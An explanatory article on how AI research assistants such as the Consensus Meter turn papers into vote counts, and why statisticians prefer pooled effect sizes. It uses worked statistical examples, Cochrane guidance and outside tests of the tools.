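# Vote counting by AI research assistants

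## How AI research tools turn papers into a count

An AI research assistant is a tool that finds scientific papers and uses them to answer a question. Consensus, Elicit, Scite and Undermind are search products for academics, and general chatbots with a search function, such as ChatGPT, do much the same for other users. Some of these tools report how many papers fall on each side of a question. Statisticians call this vote counting and have criticised it for decades, because a bare count ignores each study's size and soundness and cannot include unpublished results. A prominent example is the Consensus Meter, a coloured bar that Consensus displays with its answers to yes-or-no questions.

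*Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025), a librarian's introduction to the tool for Singapore Management University, gives an example in which the question was whether chess training causally improves children's academic performance. The meter showed 41% "yes" (seven papers), 12% "possibly" (two), 24% "mixed" (four) and 24% "no" (four), from a total of seventeen papers.

Tay looked at which papers fell into each category and judged that the evidence as a whole pointed to chess having no causal effect. None of the seven "yes" papers was in what Consensus calls tier one, meaning randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign people to groups by chance), systematic reviews and meta-analyses. The tier-one papers sat towards the negative end. Someone who sees only the bar will probably conclude instead that researchers are divided but lean towards chess helping, since "yes"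 and "possibly" together make up more than half. Some readers may even take 41% for the probability that chess works.

### One study, three votes

An invented study illustrates how a share of papers can differ from the weight of evidence. A school randomly assigns 50 children to a year of chess lessons and 50 to no lessons, then gives all 100 a mathematics test. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a measure of how widely individual children's scores spread around the average. The chess group averages 103 and the other group 100.

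The effect size is how large a difference the study found, which is 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations when we divide by the standard deviation of 15. Using standard deviations lets us compare the result with one from a study that used a different test.

Some of that difference may be luck, since the chess group may have happened to include a few more able children. The standard error is how far chance alone typically moves a study's estimate from the true value. Here it is 15 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 3 points. It shrinks as the sample grows, and with 500 children in each group it would be just under 1 point.

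Researchers call a result statistically significant when it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no effect. By convention, this means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if chess had no effect. An estimate reaches that threshold when it is about 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 5.9 points in this study. The school's 3 points fall well short, with a p-value of 0.32. This does not show that chess is useless, because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 9.

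Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. If chess adds 3 points, a trial with 50 children per group has about a 17% chance of getting a significant result, and a trial with 500 per group has about an 89% chance. The small trial will therefore probably get a non-significant result whether or not chess works.

A systematic review searches for all studies on a question by a stated method and appraises them. Many include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the effect sizes and usually gives precise studies more weight. Suppose the reviewers find one other trial, with 900 children, a gain of 0.5 points and a standard error of 1 point. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the standard error, so the larger trial gets nine times the weight of the smaller. The combined estimate is (9 × 0.5 + 1 × 3) / 10, or 0.75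 points, with a standard error of about 0.95. Both trials favoured chess, but the combined gain is less than a point and could easily be due to chance.

Vote counting skips this arithmetic, but it still needs a rule for turning each study into a vote. Three rules are common, and the 100-child trial can be counted differently under each. If the votes are significant results, the trial counts as a "no", or at least not as a "yes". If the votes are directions of effect, it counts as a "yes", because the chess group scored higher. If the votes are authors' conclusions, the count depends on how the researchers described the 3-point difference. They could write "chess lessons did not significantly improve scores" or "chess lessons show promise", so a language model that sorts papers by their conclusions could file the trial under "no", "possibly" or "yes".

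The Consensus Meter counts papers' conclusions. According to Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, a language model puts each paper into one of the four categories, and the meter displays the distribution. This differs from the older practice of counting significant results, which has its own mathematical flaw when statistical power is low (explained in the section on pooling effect sizes). But the two methods overlap in practice, because authors often base their conclusions on whether a result was significant.

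### The Consensus Meter, step by step

Consensus changes its product often, so the details below are from autumn 2025 unless otherwise noted. OpenAI's customer story *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (23 October 2025) reports more than 8 million users. It describes four agents, each a language model with a narrow task. One plans the work, one searches, one reads papers, and one assembles the answer. The story does not mention the meter, so the most detailed accounts of how papers become percentages come from librarians and other outside testers.

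According to a University of Northampton library guide, the meter appears only when the user asks a yes-or-no question, and Tay adds that the search must also find enough relevant papers. Wording also affects which papers the tool finds, so a leading question can tilt the result before the tool labels any of them. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* reports September 2025 tests in which Consensus answered questions about cupping, the practice of applying suction cups to the skin. A question about its "benefits" produced a favourable answer, while one about the "scientific consensus" produced a sober answer that stressed the lack of high-quality evidence. The two answers drew on different papers.

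Consensus next retrieves papers by combining a keyword search, which matches the words of the question, with a semantic search, which represents texts as lists of numbers and finds papers close in meaning even when they use different words. The combined search yields about 1,500 candidates. The index behind it contains more than 220 million papers according to OpenAI's customer story, and more than 400 million according to an undated product page from Anthropic, whose Claude chatbot can connect to Consensus. An index of papers leaves out studies that were never written up, and a search can miss relevant findings in the papers that are included. Elastic, which supplied search technology for the earlier Consensus 2.0, describes a search over titles and abstracts. Such a search could easily miss mathematics scores that a trial of chess and concentration reported only in the body of the article.

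Consensus then reranks the candidates by how well they match the question and by what it calls research strength, which according to Tay includes citation count, recency and the journal's reputation. The older version that Elastic describes also combined relevance with citation counts. This kind of ranking pushes obscure and possibly poor work down the list, but it can also bias the count. Tay notes that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the recent papers that refute them, so rewarding citations may place the refuted papers higher. Rewarding recency works against this bias, but nobody outside the company can tell how the two balance.

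*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, ran queries on four topics through five tools. The median paper from Consensus had 102 citations, compared with 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed, the standard medical database. ChatGPT-5's median was higher, at 130. The more heavily cited papers were not clearly bigger studies, since the number of patients did not differ significantly between tools. Four systematic reviews by human researchers had included 59 primary references on these topics, and 26 of those references appeared in none of the five tools' results. Part of that gap reflects the study's design, which took only about ten articles per query, but a free Consensus search also summarises only ten.

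Consensus summarises at most 10 papers in Quick mode, 20 in Pro and 50 in Deep. In one Deep search that Tay documents in full, twenty queries returned 1,004 hits and a search through citations added 43. Consensus dropped 333 records that were duplicates or lacked an abstract and another 141 for low relevance, then kept 50 of the 573 eligible papers that remained, or about one in eleven. Tay asks what happens if paper number 51 was the critical one. The 50 are the top of a ranking whose formula is not public, rather than a random sample, so percentages based on them may not hold for lower-ranked papers.

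When few papers are counted, each one also has a large effect on the percentages. In the chess example, the meter counted seventeen papers, although a Deep search can use up to fifty, presumably because the others did not address the question directly enough. With seventeen papers, moving one from "yes" to "mixed" shifts both categories by about six percentage points. The selection of papers can also change between runs. When Tay repeated the same Deep search minutes later, the rankings differed slightly, though the top ten to twenty papers overlapped strongly.

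The written answers can vary more than that. Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian in Montreal, asked about two ways of rebuilding the mouth after cancer surgery, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society. In Quick mode, the answer was that one technique had more complications, and in Pro mode, it was that the other did. Each answer was based on ten papers. When the McGill tester asked the same question later, the two modes agreed.

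A language model then gives each retrieved paper a stance label: "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". The label depends heavily on how much of the paper the model can read. Quick mode uses only abstracts. Pro and Deep can use the full text of open-access papers, but for most paywalled work they have only the title and abstract. Sources disagree on whether a university subscription changes this. The McGill article states that linking Consensus to a library gives it the complete papers, and a guide from the TMC Library in Texas also describes searches of the library's subscription content. Tay is more specific and probably right that the link lets the reader open the subscribed version but doesn't let the model read it. Fields that publish mostly behind paywalls, including the humanities and many social sciences, therefore get more of their labels from abstracts.

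An abstract normally contains the authors' conclusion, so a model can often match that conclusion without the full text. But the abstract may omit details that would lead a careful reader to discount the conclusion, such as how many children dropped out or whether the comparison group received any extra teaching.

A label can mislead even when it matches the paper's conclusion. *AI for Academic Research*, the medical education site LITFL's summary of a webinar by a Consensus representative, describes two ways this happens. A paper may count as supportive although the association it reports is too small to matter to patients, or it may look negative only because it had too few participants to detect an effect, like the 100-child chess trial. A label can also be wrong because the AI misread the paper, and the percentages don't show when this has happened. The TMC guide, following the company's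 own explanation, says misreading is the only one of three kinds of AI error that can occur in Consensus. The other two are citing a paper that does not exist and stating a wrong fact from the model's memory.

The labels "possibly" and "mixed" are also a problem, because few authors report their findings in those terms. Tay considers such labels the tool's judgements, not the papers' conclusions. "Mixed" might cover a trial in which chess helped with arithmetic but not reading, or a review that found conflicting studies. A stronger model would misread papers less often, but it would still have to put both cases in the same category.

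Finally, Consensus divides the number of papers under each label by the total and displays the result. Each paper counts once, so a study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000, and a study that finds an effect of 0.1 standard deviations counts as much as one that finds 0.8. A meta-analysis that combines twenty trials also counts once, as does each of those trials that the search returned. For each label, the interface shows the average publication year, citation count and journal rank, along with the number of tier-one papers, which is how Tay spotted the pattern in the chess results. These details do not affect the percentages. A language model also assigns the study-design labels, which can be wrong, and even a correct label does not show whether the researchers ran a trial well.

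In a test reported by the McGill Office for Science and Society, a Quick search for "Can ivermectin treat cancer?" produced a meter on which most of the evidence seemed to favour the antiparasitic drug, while the text beside it stated that there was not enough evidence in humans. Both could accurately describe the same papers if, as the McGill article implies, the favourable ones were largely about animals. The question did not specify humans, so the count did not separate results in mice from results in patients. The tester found similarly skewed meters for craniosacral therapy, for essential oils and memory, and for fentanyl passing through the skin. The fentanyl result probably has a comparable cause. Medical patches deliver the drug through skin slowly and by design, so papers about them can count as a "yes" on a question that most people ask because they fear brief accidental contact.

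### Counts in Scite and in chatbot prose

Scite collects the passages in which later papers cite a given paper, and a classifier sorts each passage as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the earlier work. A user who looks up a chess trial might see 12 supporting and 3 contrasting citations. These votes concern one paper's findings, whereas the Consensus Meter's votes concern a question. A later paper can count more than once if it cites the trial in several places. Scite misses a failed replication if it doesn't cite the original or if Scite cannot obtain its text. Most citations are mentions, so the supporting and contrasting figures usually rest on a small fraction of the total. They can help a reader find papers that disagree with a result, but a ratio of 12 to 3 is again an unweighted count, and it depends on authors who had their own reasons for choosing whom to cite.

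A chatbot can also count votes in prose, without a meter. Sentences such as "most studies find a benefit" or "the evidence is mixed" report a tally in words, and they are harder to check than a bar because they give neither the number of papers nor the rule for sorting them. The McGill Office for Science and Society found a clear example in Consensus's written summaries. Its tester asked three times how safe it is to take acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy. Two of the summaries stated that "some studies" had found no increased risk of low birth weight, which leaves open what the other studies found. The other summary attributed the same finding to "large studies and systematic reviews", which tells the reader what kind of evidence supports the claim.

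### Five views of what to report

People disagree about how an AI assistant should answer a question such as whether chess improves school performance. Some think a count is good enough if the reader can see what went into it, because it is quick, easy to grasp and shows where papers disagree. Many statisticians would prefer a pooled estimate from a meta-analysis, which gives the effect in test points with a margin of error. Others reply that pooling published results only averages their distortions, and that the estimate needs correcting for unpublished studies. Some would grade the verdict by how well the studies were designed and conducted, so that a few good trials can outweigh many weak ones. Others want the assistant to report the conclusions of existing systematic reviews and experts in the field instead of doing its own synthesis.

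## The case for counting papers

Defenders of counting argue that, without a tally, someone with ten minutes to find out whether chess lessons help at school will probably read one study, which may be the one a chess club chose to promote. A tally puts that study beside a dozen others within seconds, whereas a systematic review often takes a team a year or more. Readers can also trace a tally back to its papers. According to Tay, Consensus's Deep reports colour each citation green, yellow, orange or red to match its paper's stance label.

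Counting also requires little information from each study. One study may measure the effect of chess on mathematics scores and another on school grades, while a third reports only that the chess group did better. A reviewer would struggle to average these results but can still record which group did better in each study.

An article in The Skeptic, written soon after Consensus launched in 2022, adds a political argument. People who want to discredit mainstream science often succeed just by making it look contested, as the tobacco industry did, and a tool that shows where the literature converges would make that harder. The writer tested Consensus on claims from the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that campaigns against climate policies. The group had put out a press release titled "Coral Reefs Are Not Declining", but when the writer asked Consensus whether coral reefs are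 declining, the answer showed that the literature disagreed with the group. The answer to a question about polar bear numbers also went against the group, but less strongly.

The writer did not claim that either result accurately described the literature, and warned that apparent agreement on a new subject can disappear, as it sometimes did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The argument is strongest for mature subjects where nearly all papers agree, because a few wrong labels would barely change the overall result.

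Consensus makes broad claims for its product as a whole. *Consensus*, the company's undated listing on an Allen Institute for AI website, promises to "assess the quality of evidence, and synthesize answers across multiple papers". Descriptions of the meter are more modest. LITFL, summarising the webinar by a company representative, calls it a "navigation aid" for finding which studies appear to disagree and why. The reader is then meant to compare the studies' participants, treatments, outcomes and length of follow-up. Tay adds that Consensus does not recommend using the meter as "a mini meta-analysis".

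Tay also defends the meter only for this first look. He likens it to "reading the room", the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield's phrase for getting a quick sense of what researchers in a field think. He would use it to start a scoping study, a preliminary survey of existing research, and to teach undergraduates, as long as the teacher discusses its limits. The breakdown can reveal useful patterns. For example, if the "no" papers are mostly recent, later work may have refuted the earlier findings. A misleading percentage does little harm to readers who go on to the papers, but those who stop at the meter will take it as the answer.

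### Counting directions of effect

Statisticians accept one kind of count, in which the reviewer records only which group did better in each study, ignoring whether the result was significant and how the paper describes it. If chess makes no difference, twelve such studies are like twelve tosses of a fair coin, each as likely to favour chess as ordinary lessons.

The sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. Suppose 10 of 12 studies favour chess. Twelve tosses have 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely sequences. Of these, 66 have exactly ten heads, 12 have eleven and 1 has twelve, so the probability of ten or more heads is 79/4,096, or about 0.019. Ten or more tails would be just as lopsided, so we double this figure to get a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. If only 9 of the 12 studies favoured chess, the p-value would be 0.15,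 so one misclassified study can decide whether the result is significant.

A direction count is much better than a count of significant results at detecting a real effect in small studies. If chess really adds 3 points in twelve trials like the one in the invented example, with 50 children per group, each trial has a 17% chance of a significant result. Only about two of the twelve would count as a "yes", and chess would seem to have failed. But each trial has an 84% chance of favouring chess, because the true gain equals one standard error and an estimate falls short of the true gain by more than that only 16% of the time. About ten of the twelve trials would favour chess, and the sign test would give a significant result for about 71% of such sets of twelve.

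The count also becomes more reliable as studies accumulate. Suppose chess adds only 1 point, so that a trial of this size favours chess 63% of the time. The majority of five trials is then right 73% of the time, the majority of 25 is right 91% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right more than 99% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to show that a large enough jury will almost always reach the right verdict if each juror is right slightly more often than not.

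The studies have to be independent, as Condorcet's jurors do. If five of the ten papers that favour chess report on the same trial, there are only eight trials, six of which favour chess, and the p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.29.

The studies must also be unselected. Suppose chess does nothing, but researchers publish every favourable result and only half of the unfavourable ones. Two-thirds of the published studies will then favour chess, and adding more of them makes the false effect look more significant. If 8 out of 12 studies favour chess, the p-value is 0.39, but if 40 out of 60 do, it is about 0.01.

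Finally, the studies need to estimate roughly the same effect. Suppose chess raises scores by half a point in nine schools and lowers them by 5 points in three others, perhaps because those three gave up mathematics lessons to make room for it. Three-quarters of accurate studies would favour chess, although the average effect across the twelve schools is a loss of almost a point.

### The rules for reviewers

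Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, publishes a widely used handbook on conducting them. One chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), sorts the ways of combining studies by how much reviewers should rely on them.

| Method | What reviewers can learn from it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of effect sizes | The average effect, its precision and what changes it | Preferable |
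| Median and range of effect sizes | How widely the observed effects vary | Acceptable |
| Combining p-values | Whether there is an effect in at least one study | Acceptable |
| Counting directions of effect | Whether there is any evidence of an effect | Acceptable |
| Counting significant results | Little, since small studies of real effects count as failures | Unacceptable |
| Counting by subjective rules | Little, since the rules vary and have poor validity | Unacceptable |

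McKenzie and Brennan allow a direction count when a meta-analysis is impossible, for example because papers report only the direction of the effect or use measures that reviewers cannot convert to a common scale. Each study contributes one outcome. Reviewers should show the count alongside any effect sizes they have, and should acknowledge that it ignores effect size and study size. They can also give the share of studies that favour the treatment, with a confidence interval. If 10 of 12 studies favour it, the share is 83%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 95%, so the result is compatible with a near-even split.

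The chapter supports part of the defenders' case. A direction count can include studies that a meta-analysis would have to leave out, and McKenzie and Brennan consider the acceptable methods potentially better than a study-by-study narrative, in which a reviewer can emphasise favoured findings without justification. But they reject the idea that counting gets around differences between studies. If the participants or treatments differ too much for an average to make sense, a count won't make sense either. Concerns about missing or biased studies apply equally to both methods. Counting is therefore reasonable when the numbers are missing, but not when the studies address different questions.

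Subjective rules, which mix direction, significance and size, are closest to what a language model does when it labels papers. McKenzie and Brennan's example is a review of courses that teach clinicians how to improve the quality of care. The review classed a result as beneficial if it was statistically significant or, where a paper didn't report significance, if the effect was larger than 10%. Even this explicit rule fails the handbook's standard, because reviewers choose such cut-offs differently and describing them in detail gives them only "a veneer of legitimacy". McKenzie and Brennan also treat phrases such as "most studies found" as informal vote counting, which writers often do without realising it.

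Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, estimate that 32% of health-related reviews of interventions contain no meta-analysis, and found that many of these describe their methods poorly. Their guideline is a nine-item checklist for reporting such reviews, and it does not itself prohibit any method. Reviewers must state how they grouped the studies, what they extracted from each one, how they combined the results and why they gave some studies priority. They must also assess the certainty of the evidence, or how far a reader can trust the findings as a whole.

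The checklist also requires wording that fits the method. A reviewer who has counted directions may write that there is evidence that chess has an effect, but not that it produces a large improvement. The reviewer must also identify the studies behind each finding and explain how the choice of method limits the conclusion. Campbell and colleagues point out that a count makes some of this difficult. A reviewer who knows only that ten studies had positive effects and two had negative ones cannot easily judge how consistent the effects are. Some reviewers draw an effect direction plot, which shows each study's result as an arrow, with larger arrows for larger samples, so readers can see whether small studies supplied most of the votes.

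In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of AI systems that decide which of their components, or which of several models, should handle each input. The studies used different tests and baselines, so Mai and colleagues could not pool effect sizes. Following SWiM, they counted how many reports claimed an improvement over their own baseline. Among the reports that covered quality, 86% of those on systems that blend several components claimed better quality, compared with 68% of those on systems that choose one.

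Mai and colleagues do not conclude that blending works 86% of the time. The researchers in each study chose their own baseline, and favourable results are more likely to be published, so "absolute proportions overstate benefit". They consider it more informative to compare blending with systems that choose one component, since these biases may affect both groups. That comparison can still mislead if unfavourable results go unreported more often in one group. Among the blending reports that gave a result for computing cost, 43% claimed a saving, but 47% of all blending reports gave no such result, compared with 19% for the systems that choose one component. If the reports without a result are counted as showing no saving, the 43% falls to 22%. Mai and colleagues rated the certainty of all their performance comparisons as low or very low.

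### How the meter performed in an outside test

The McGill Office for Science and Society tested Consensus over a few days in 2025, mostly in the free Quick mode. The tester found that the meter often did not match the written summary beside it. The clearest case was the ivermectin question, where the meter favoured the drug but the summary did not. The tester also saw a skewed meter for ear seeds, small beads taped to the ear as a form of acupressure.

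The question about fentanyl and skin also produced a skewed bar. The tester put a version of it to seven other AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Elicit, asking whether the drug can be "quickly absorbed by the skin and cause adverse reactions". The tester judged that all eight tools, including Consensus in its Pro mode, gave good written answers. Yet the meter shown with the Pro answer made it look as if the answer was yes. The model had evidently found enough information to answer correctly in prose, so the failure probably lay in labelling and counting the papers, and a better search might not have fixed it.

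The written answers were sometimes no better than the bar. Consensus credited ear acupuncture with "some health benefits", including for obesity. The tester explained that the tool cannot judge whether a treatment is plausible, and that much of the criticism of implausible treatments appears in blogs, magazines and podcasts, which Consensus does not search. If mainly enthusiasts write papers about a treatment, a tally will largely reflect their views, even if the model reads every paper correctly. The tester found no invented references, so these errors seem to have come from real papers.

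The McGill article quotes the company's website but includes no reply from Consensus to the findings. It shows that the meter can be badly wrong, but not how often. One person chose the questions, and several were about alternative medicine, where a positive skew is especially likely. The article also does not report how many meters the tester examined or how many were accurate. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Academic Research* (Apata, Kwok and Lee, July 2025), a review of the Consensus app, found that no empirical study had yet examined whether the tool's promised advantages lead to measurably better searches or help researchers in their work.

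### Why a tally of abstracts is not a direction count

The Consensus Meter resembles the count that Cochrane accepts, but the votes are different. In a direction count, a vote against chess means that the other group scored higher. A "no" on the meter can also mean that the chess group scored higher but the difference was not significant. The sign test assumes that votes would split evenly if there were no effect, but stance labels have no such baseline. If chess did nothing and the labels followed significance, only about one trial in forty would get a "yes" by chance. If authors described every small gain as promising, about half would. A reader who sees 41% "yes" cannot tell which of these rates to compare it with.

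Some questions do not have a direction. When Tay asked whether certain personality traits influence career success, the meter showed 94% "yes" (16 papers) and 6% "mixed" (one paper). A sign test would be meaningless here, even though 16 out of 17 would give a p-value below 0.001. A study that found that conscientious people earn more and a study that found that anxious people earn less would both count as a "yes", so chance would not split the papers evenly. The meter shows that most of these papers report some connection, but readers still need to find out which traits matter and in which direction.

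A sign test cannot use the labels "possibly" and "mixed", even where a study's result has a clear direction. Leaving them out of the chess tally gives seven papers against four, and a p-value of 0.55 if we generously treat the remaining labels as directions. To find the actual directions, the model would have to choose one outcome for each study, as McKenzie and Brennan require, and look up which group did better. The abstract may not report this, because authors usually have room for only a few results and may choose the favourable ones. If chess has no effect and a trial measures five unrelated outcomes, there is a 97% chance that at least one will favour chess.

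Full text and explicit instructions reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Mai and colleagues extracted the results of 119 reports twice, using a fixed set of categories. The two extractions agreed on the direction of the effect for quality in 89% of reports and for computing cost in 82%. This level of error would matter little in a count of 2,000 studies if the mistakes fell equally on both sides, but it could easily affect two or three votes in a tally of seventeen papers.

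The meter also does not meet the conditions under which a direction count becomes more reliable as studies accumulate. Its papers are not independent, because a search can return both a meta-analysis and the trials that went into it. They are also selected, first by journals, which publish some results more readily than others, and then by a search ranking that favours citations. And when the ivermectin bar combines experiments on cells or mice with evidence from patients, its papers do not estimate the same effect. Retrieving fifty papers instead of ten makes the percentages look more precise but does not correct any of these problems.

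A better research assistant could fix some of these faults by choosing one outcome in advance, counting each trial once, keeping animal studies separate from human ones, and reporting the direction of each effect instead of the paper's conclusion. Reviewers could defend such a count when they have no usable effect sizes. But it would still give equal weight to trials of 100 and 1,000 children, and a parent deciding whether to pay for chess lessons could not learn from it whether to expect a gain of half a point or ten.

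## The case for pooling effect sizes

Statisticians who favour meta-analysis object to vote counting because it doesn't measure the size of an effect, which they argue is what matters. *Primary, secondary and meta-analysis of research* (Glass, 1976) introduced the term "meta-analysis". Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin then worked out much of the mathematics, and Michael Borenstein and colleagues later wrote a standard textbook.

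### Why more studies can make a count worse

By the late 1970s, there were about a hundred studies on class size and achievement. Glass (2022), in *Understanding Meta-Analyses*, recalls that the typical review of the time was a long list of positive and negative findings followed by a call for more research. Many reviewers drew conclusions from such lists using a rule that Light and Smith (1971) had described in *Accumulating evidence*. The reviewer sorts studies by whether their results are significantly positive, significantly negative or non-significant, and takes the result of the largest group as the overall finding.

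According to Cook and Leviton (1980), in *Reviewing the literature*, Light and Smith criticised this rule for ignoring both the size of each effect and the direction of the non-significant ones. Readers could seldom correct for this by counting directions themselves. Cook and Leviton cite a 1978 sample of reviews in the behavioural sciences, in which only 4 of the 28 that reported individual studies' results also gave the direction of non-significant findings.

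Hedges and Olkin (1980), in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis*, found that adding studies can make vote counting less likely to reach the right answer, even though more data normally make a method more accurate.

Suppose that an effect is real, that each of *k* independent studies has power *p* to detect it, and that the reviewer accepts the effect only if more than a share *c* of the studies are significant. The share of significant studies has mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*), so it gets closer to *p* as *k* grows. The chance that the reviewer accepts the effect therefore approaches one if *p* is greater than *c*, and zero if *p* is less than *c*.

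For example, suppose that each study compares 20 treated people with 20 untreated people, and that the treatment improves scores by 0.5 standard deviations. In a study this small, the observed difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. That is more than the true effect, so most studies will miss the threshold, and the power is about 0.34. The table compares a reviewer who requires a majority of significant results with one who pools the effect sizes.

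| Number of studies | Chance that a majority are significant | Standard error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.03 |

With ten studies, a reviewer who counts votes will miss the effect about eleven times out of twelve. Pooling the same ten studies will usually give an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6, and the estimate will differ significantly from zero more than 99% of the time.

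Using three boxes instead of a simple majority barely changes this, because significant results in the wrong direction are so rare here that nearly every study is either "positive" or "not significant". In this example, a reviewer who required only a quarter of the studies to be significant would eventually be right. But the same threshold would fail for trials like the 100-child chess study, which had 17% power to detect a gain of 3 points. To choose a suitable threshold, the reviewer would need to know the studies' power, which depends on the effect size that the review is meant to estimate.

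The result does not apply to counts of directions. Even counts of significant results work if the studies are big enough. McKenzie and Brennan, citing later work by Hedges and Jack Vevea, make an exception for large studies of effects that are at least moderate. For a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations, a study's power passes 50% at about 32 people per group. For the 3-point chess gain, or 0.2 standard deviations, reaching that power requires about 193 children per group.

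Low power also makes consistent research look contradictory. In *The Vote Counting Trap*, Del Re imagines ten studies of a depression treatment, five significant and five not, which most people would call inconsistent. Del Re then simulates identical studies with 68 participants each and a true correlation of 0.22. Their power is about 44%, so a nearly even split is expected even though every study measures the same effect. A chatbot that calls such evidence "mixed" is treating chance variation as real disagreement between the studies.

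### How common low power is

The Hedges and Olkin result would matter little if researchers usually ran large studies. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) checked this for political science using 16,649 statistical tests from 351 meta-analyses. For each test, they treated the average effect in its meta-analysis as the true effect and calculated the chance that a test with that standard error would detect it.

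Median power was about 10%. Only a fifth of the tests reached 50% power, and a tenth reached 80%, the level researchers usually aim for. Arel-Bundock and colleagues also surveyed 131 specialists in political science methods, who guessed on average that 66% of tests had at least 50% power.

These estimates depend on the averages being right. If published results exaggerate effects, as is likely, true power is even lower. The researchers who ran the tests may have been looking for effects larger than the averages, but even when Arel-Bundock and colleagues multiplied every average effect by five, a third of the tests had less than 50% power. Power also varied widely between topics. Most had median power below 10%, but a substantial share had more than 80%, so a count of significant results could work well on one question and fail on another.

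If researchers ran ten tests with 10% power each and reported them all, most of the ten would be significant only about once in 7,000 tries. Yet 47% of the tests in the collection were significant. Selective reporting probably explains much of the gap, so a real tally may reflect what researchers chose to publish as much as low power.

Other fields have similar problems. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children*, a review, found that only 8 of 33 studies had better than even odds of detecting a medium-sized effect. *Do open educational resources improve student learning* examines 42 comparisons between courses with free textbooks and courses with commercial ones. Free textbooks can help only students who would otherwise have no textbook. If they do help those students, about 18 of the 42 results should be significant when 40% of students would have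 had the commercial book anyway, and about 5 when 80% would have. Someone counting votes would reject free textbooks in both cases, even though the calculation assumes that they work.

### Pooling three studies by hand

To pool studies, a reviewer needs each one's effect size in standard deviations, along with its standard error. Viechtbauer, in *An introduction to meta-analysis*, gives the usual formula for the square of the standard error, called the sampling variance, where *d* is the effect size and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups:

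variance = 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + *d*² / (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))

With the same weights as in the earlier two-trial example (one divided by the variance), the pooled estimate and its standard error are:

pooled estimate = sum of (weight × *d*) / sum of weights

standard error = 1 / √(sum of weights)

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that these weights give the most precise average possible. Viechtbauer traces the idea, which is older than meta-analysis, to physicists and agricultural researchers of the 1930s, who had to combine several measurements of the same constant or several trials of the same fertiliser.

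Suppose three new chess trials produce these results:

| Trial | Children per group | Effect size | p-value | Variance | Weight | Weight × effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.0202 | 49.4 | 14.8 |
| B | 40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.0508 | 19.7 | 6.9 |
| C | 25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.0816 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | | | | | 81.4 | 26.6 |

The pooled estimate is 26.6/81.4, or 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of 1/√81.4, or 0.11. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.54, and the p-value is 0.003. On the mathematics test with a standard deviation of 15, that is a gain of about 5 points, probably between 2 and 8.

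Only trial A is significant, so a vote count goes against chess, two to one. But the three trials agree closely, and together they are stronger evidence for chess than A alone. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics text, makes this point with a similar example about ibuprofen and depression. Each small, nonsignificant study that supports the effect should make a reader more confident in it, but makes a reader who counts votes less confident. Pooling three studies can even reveal a significant effect when none of them is significant alone.

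*An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) describes a real case from medicine, the first randomised trial of aspirin for preventing repeat heart attacks, which Peter Elwood, Archie Cochrane and colleagues published in 1974. The results suggested a benefit but were not statistically significant, so a vote count would have counted the trial against aspirin. Elwood and Cochrane combined its results with those of later trials as they became available.

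Vote counting and pooling effect sizes have led to different conclusions about psychotherapy. Cook and Leviton describe an influential 1971 review that sorted studies only by whether their results were statistically significant. Some of the studies had only 10 or 12 participants, and the reviewer appears to have given them the same weight as studies with more than 400. Reviews of this kind disagreed about whether psychotherapy worked. In 1977, Smith and Glass averaged the effect sizes and concluded that every type of therapy they examined improved outcomes by at least half a standard deviation.

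The method can also change what people conclude from the same studies. Cook and Leviton report a 1980 experiment in which Harris Cooper and Robert Rosenthal randomly assigned students and academics to review a set of papers in the traditional way or with meta-analysis. Those who used meta-analysis saw more support for the effect. The experiment does not show which group was right, but studies with low statistical power often miss real effects, which suggests that traditional reviewers will often be too pessimistic.

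Pooling is harder for a research assistant than counting. The assistant has to find averages, standard deviations and group sizes, which abstracts often omit, and read them correctly. Many papers print the standard error of each group's average where a reader might expect the standard deviation. In the 100-child trial, that standard error is 15/√50, or about 2.1 points. An assistant that mistook it for the standard deviation would calculate an effect of 1.4 instead of 0.2. In a large study, a mistake like this could change the whole pooled result, while mislabelling a paper changes a vote count by only one.

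### When small studies outvote a large one

Vote counting can also make a useless treatment look effective. *Why vote-counting is bad* describes two small studies, with 50 participants between them, that found large, significant effects, and a follow-up with 550 participants that found almost no effect. A vote count would still favor the treatment two to one.

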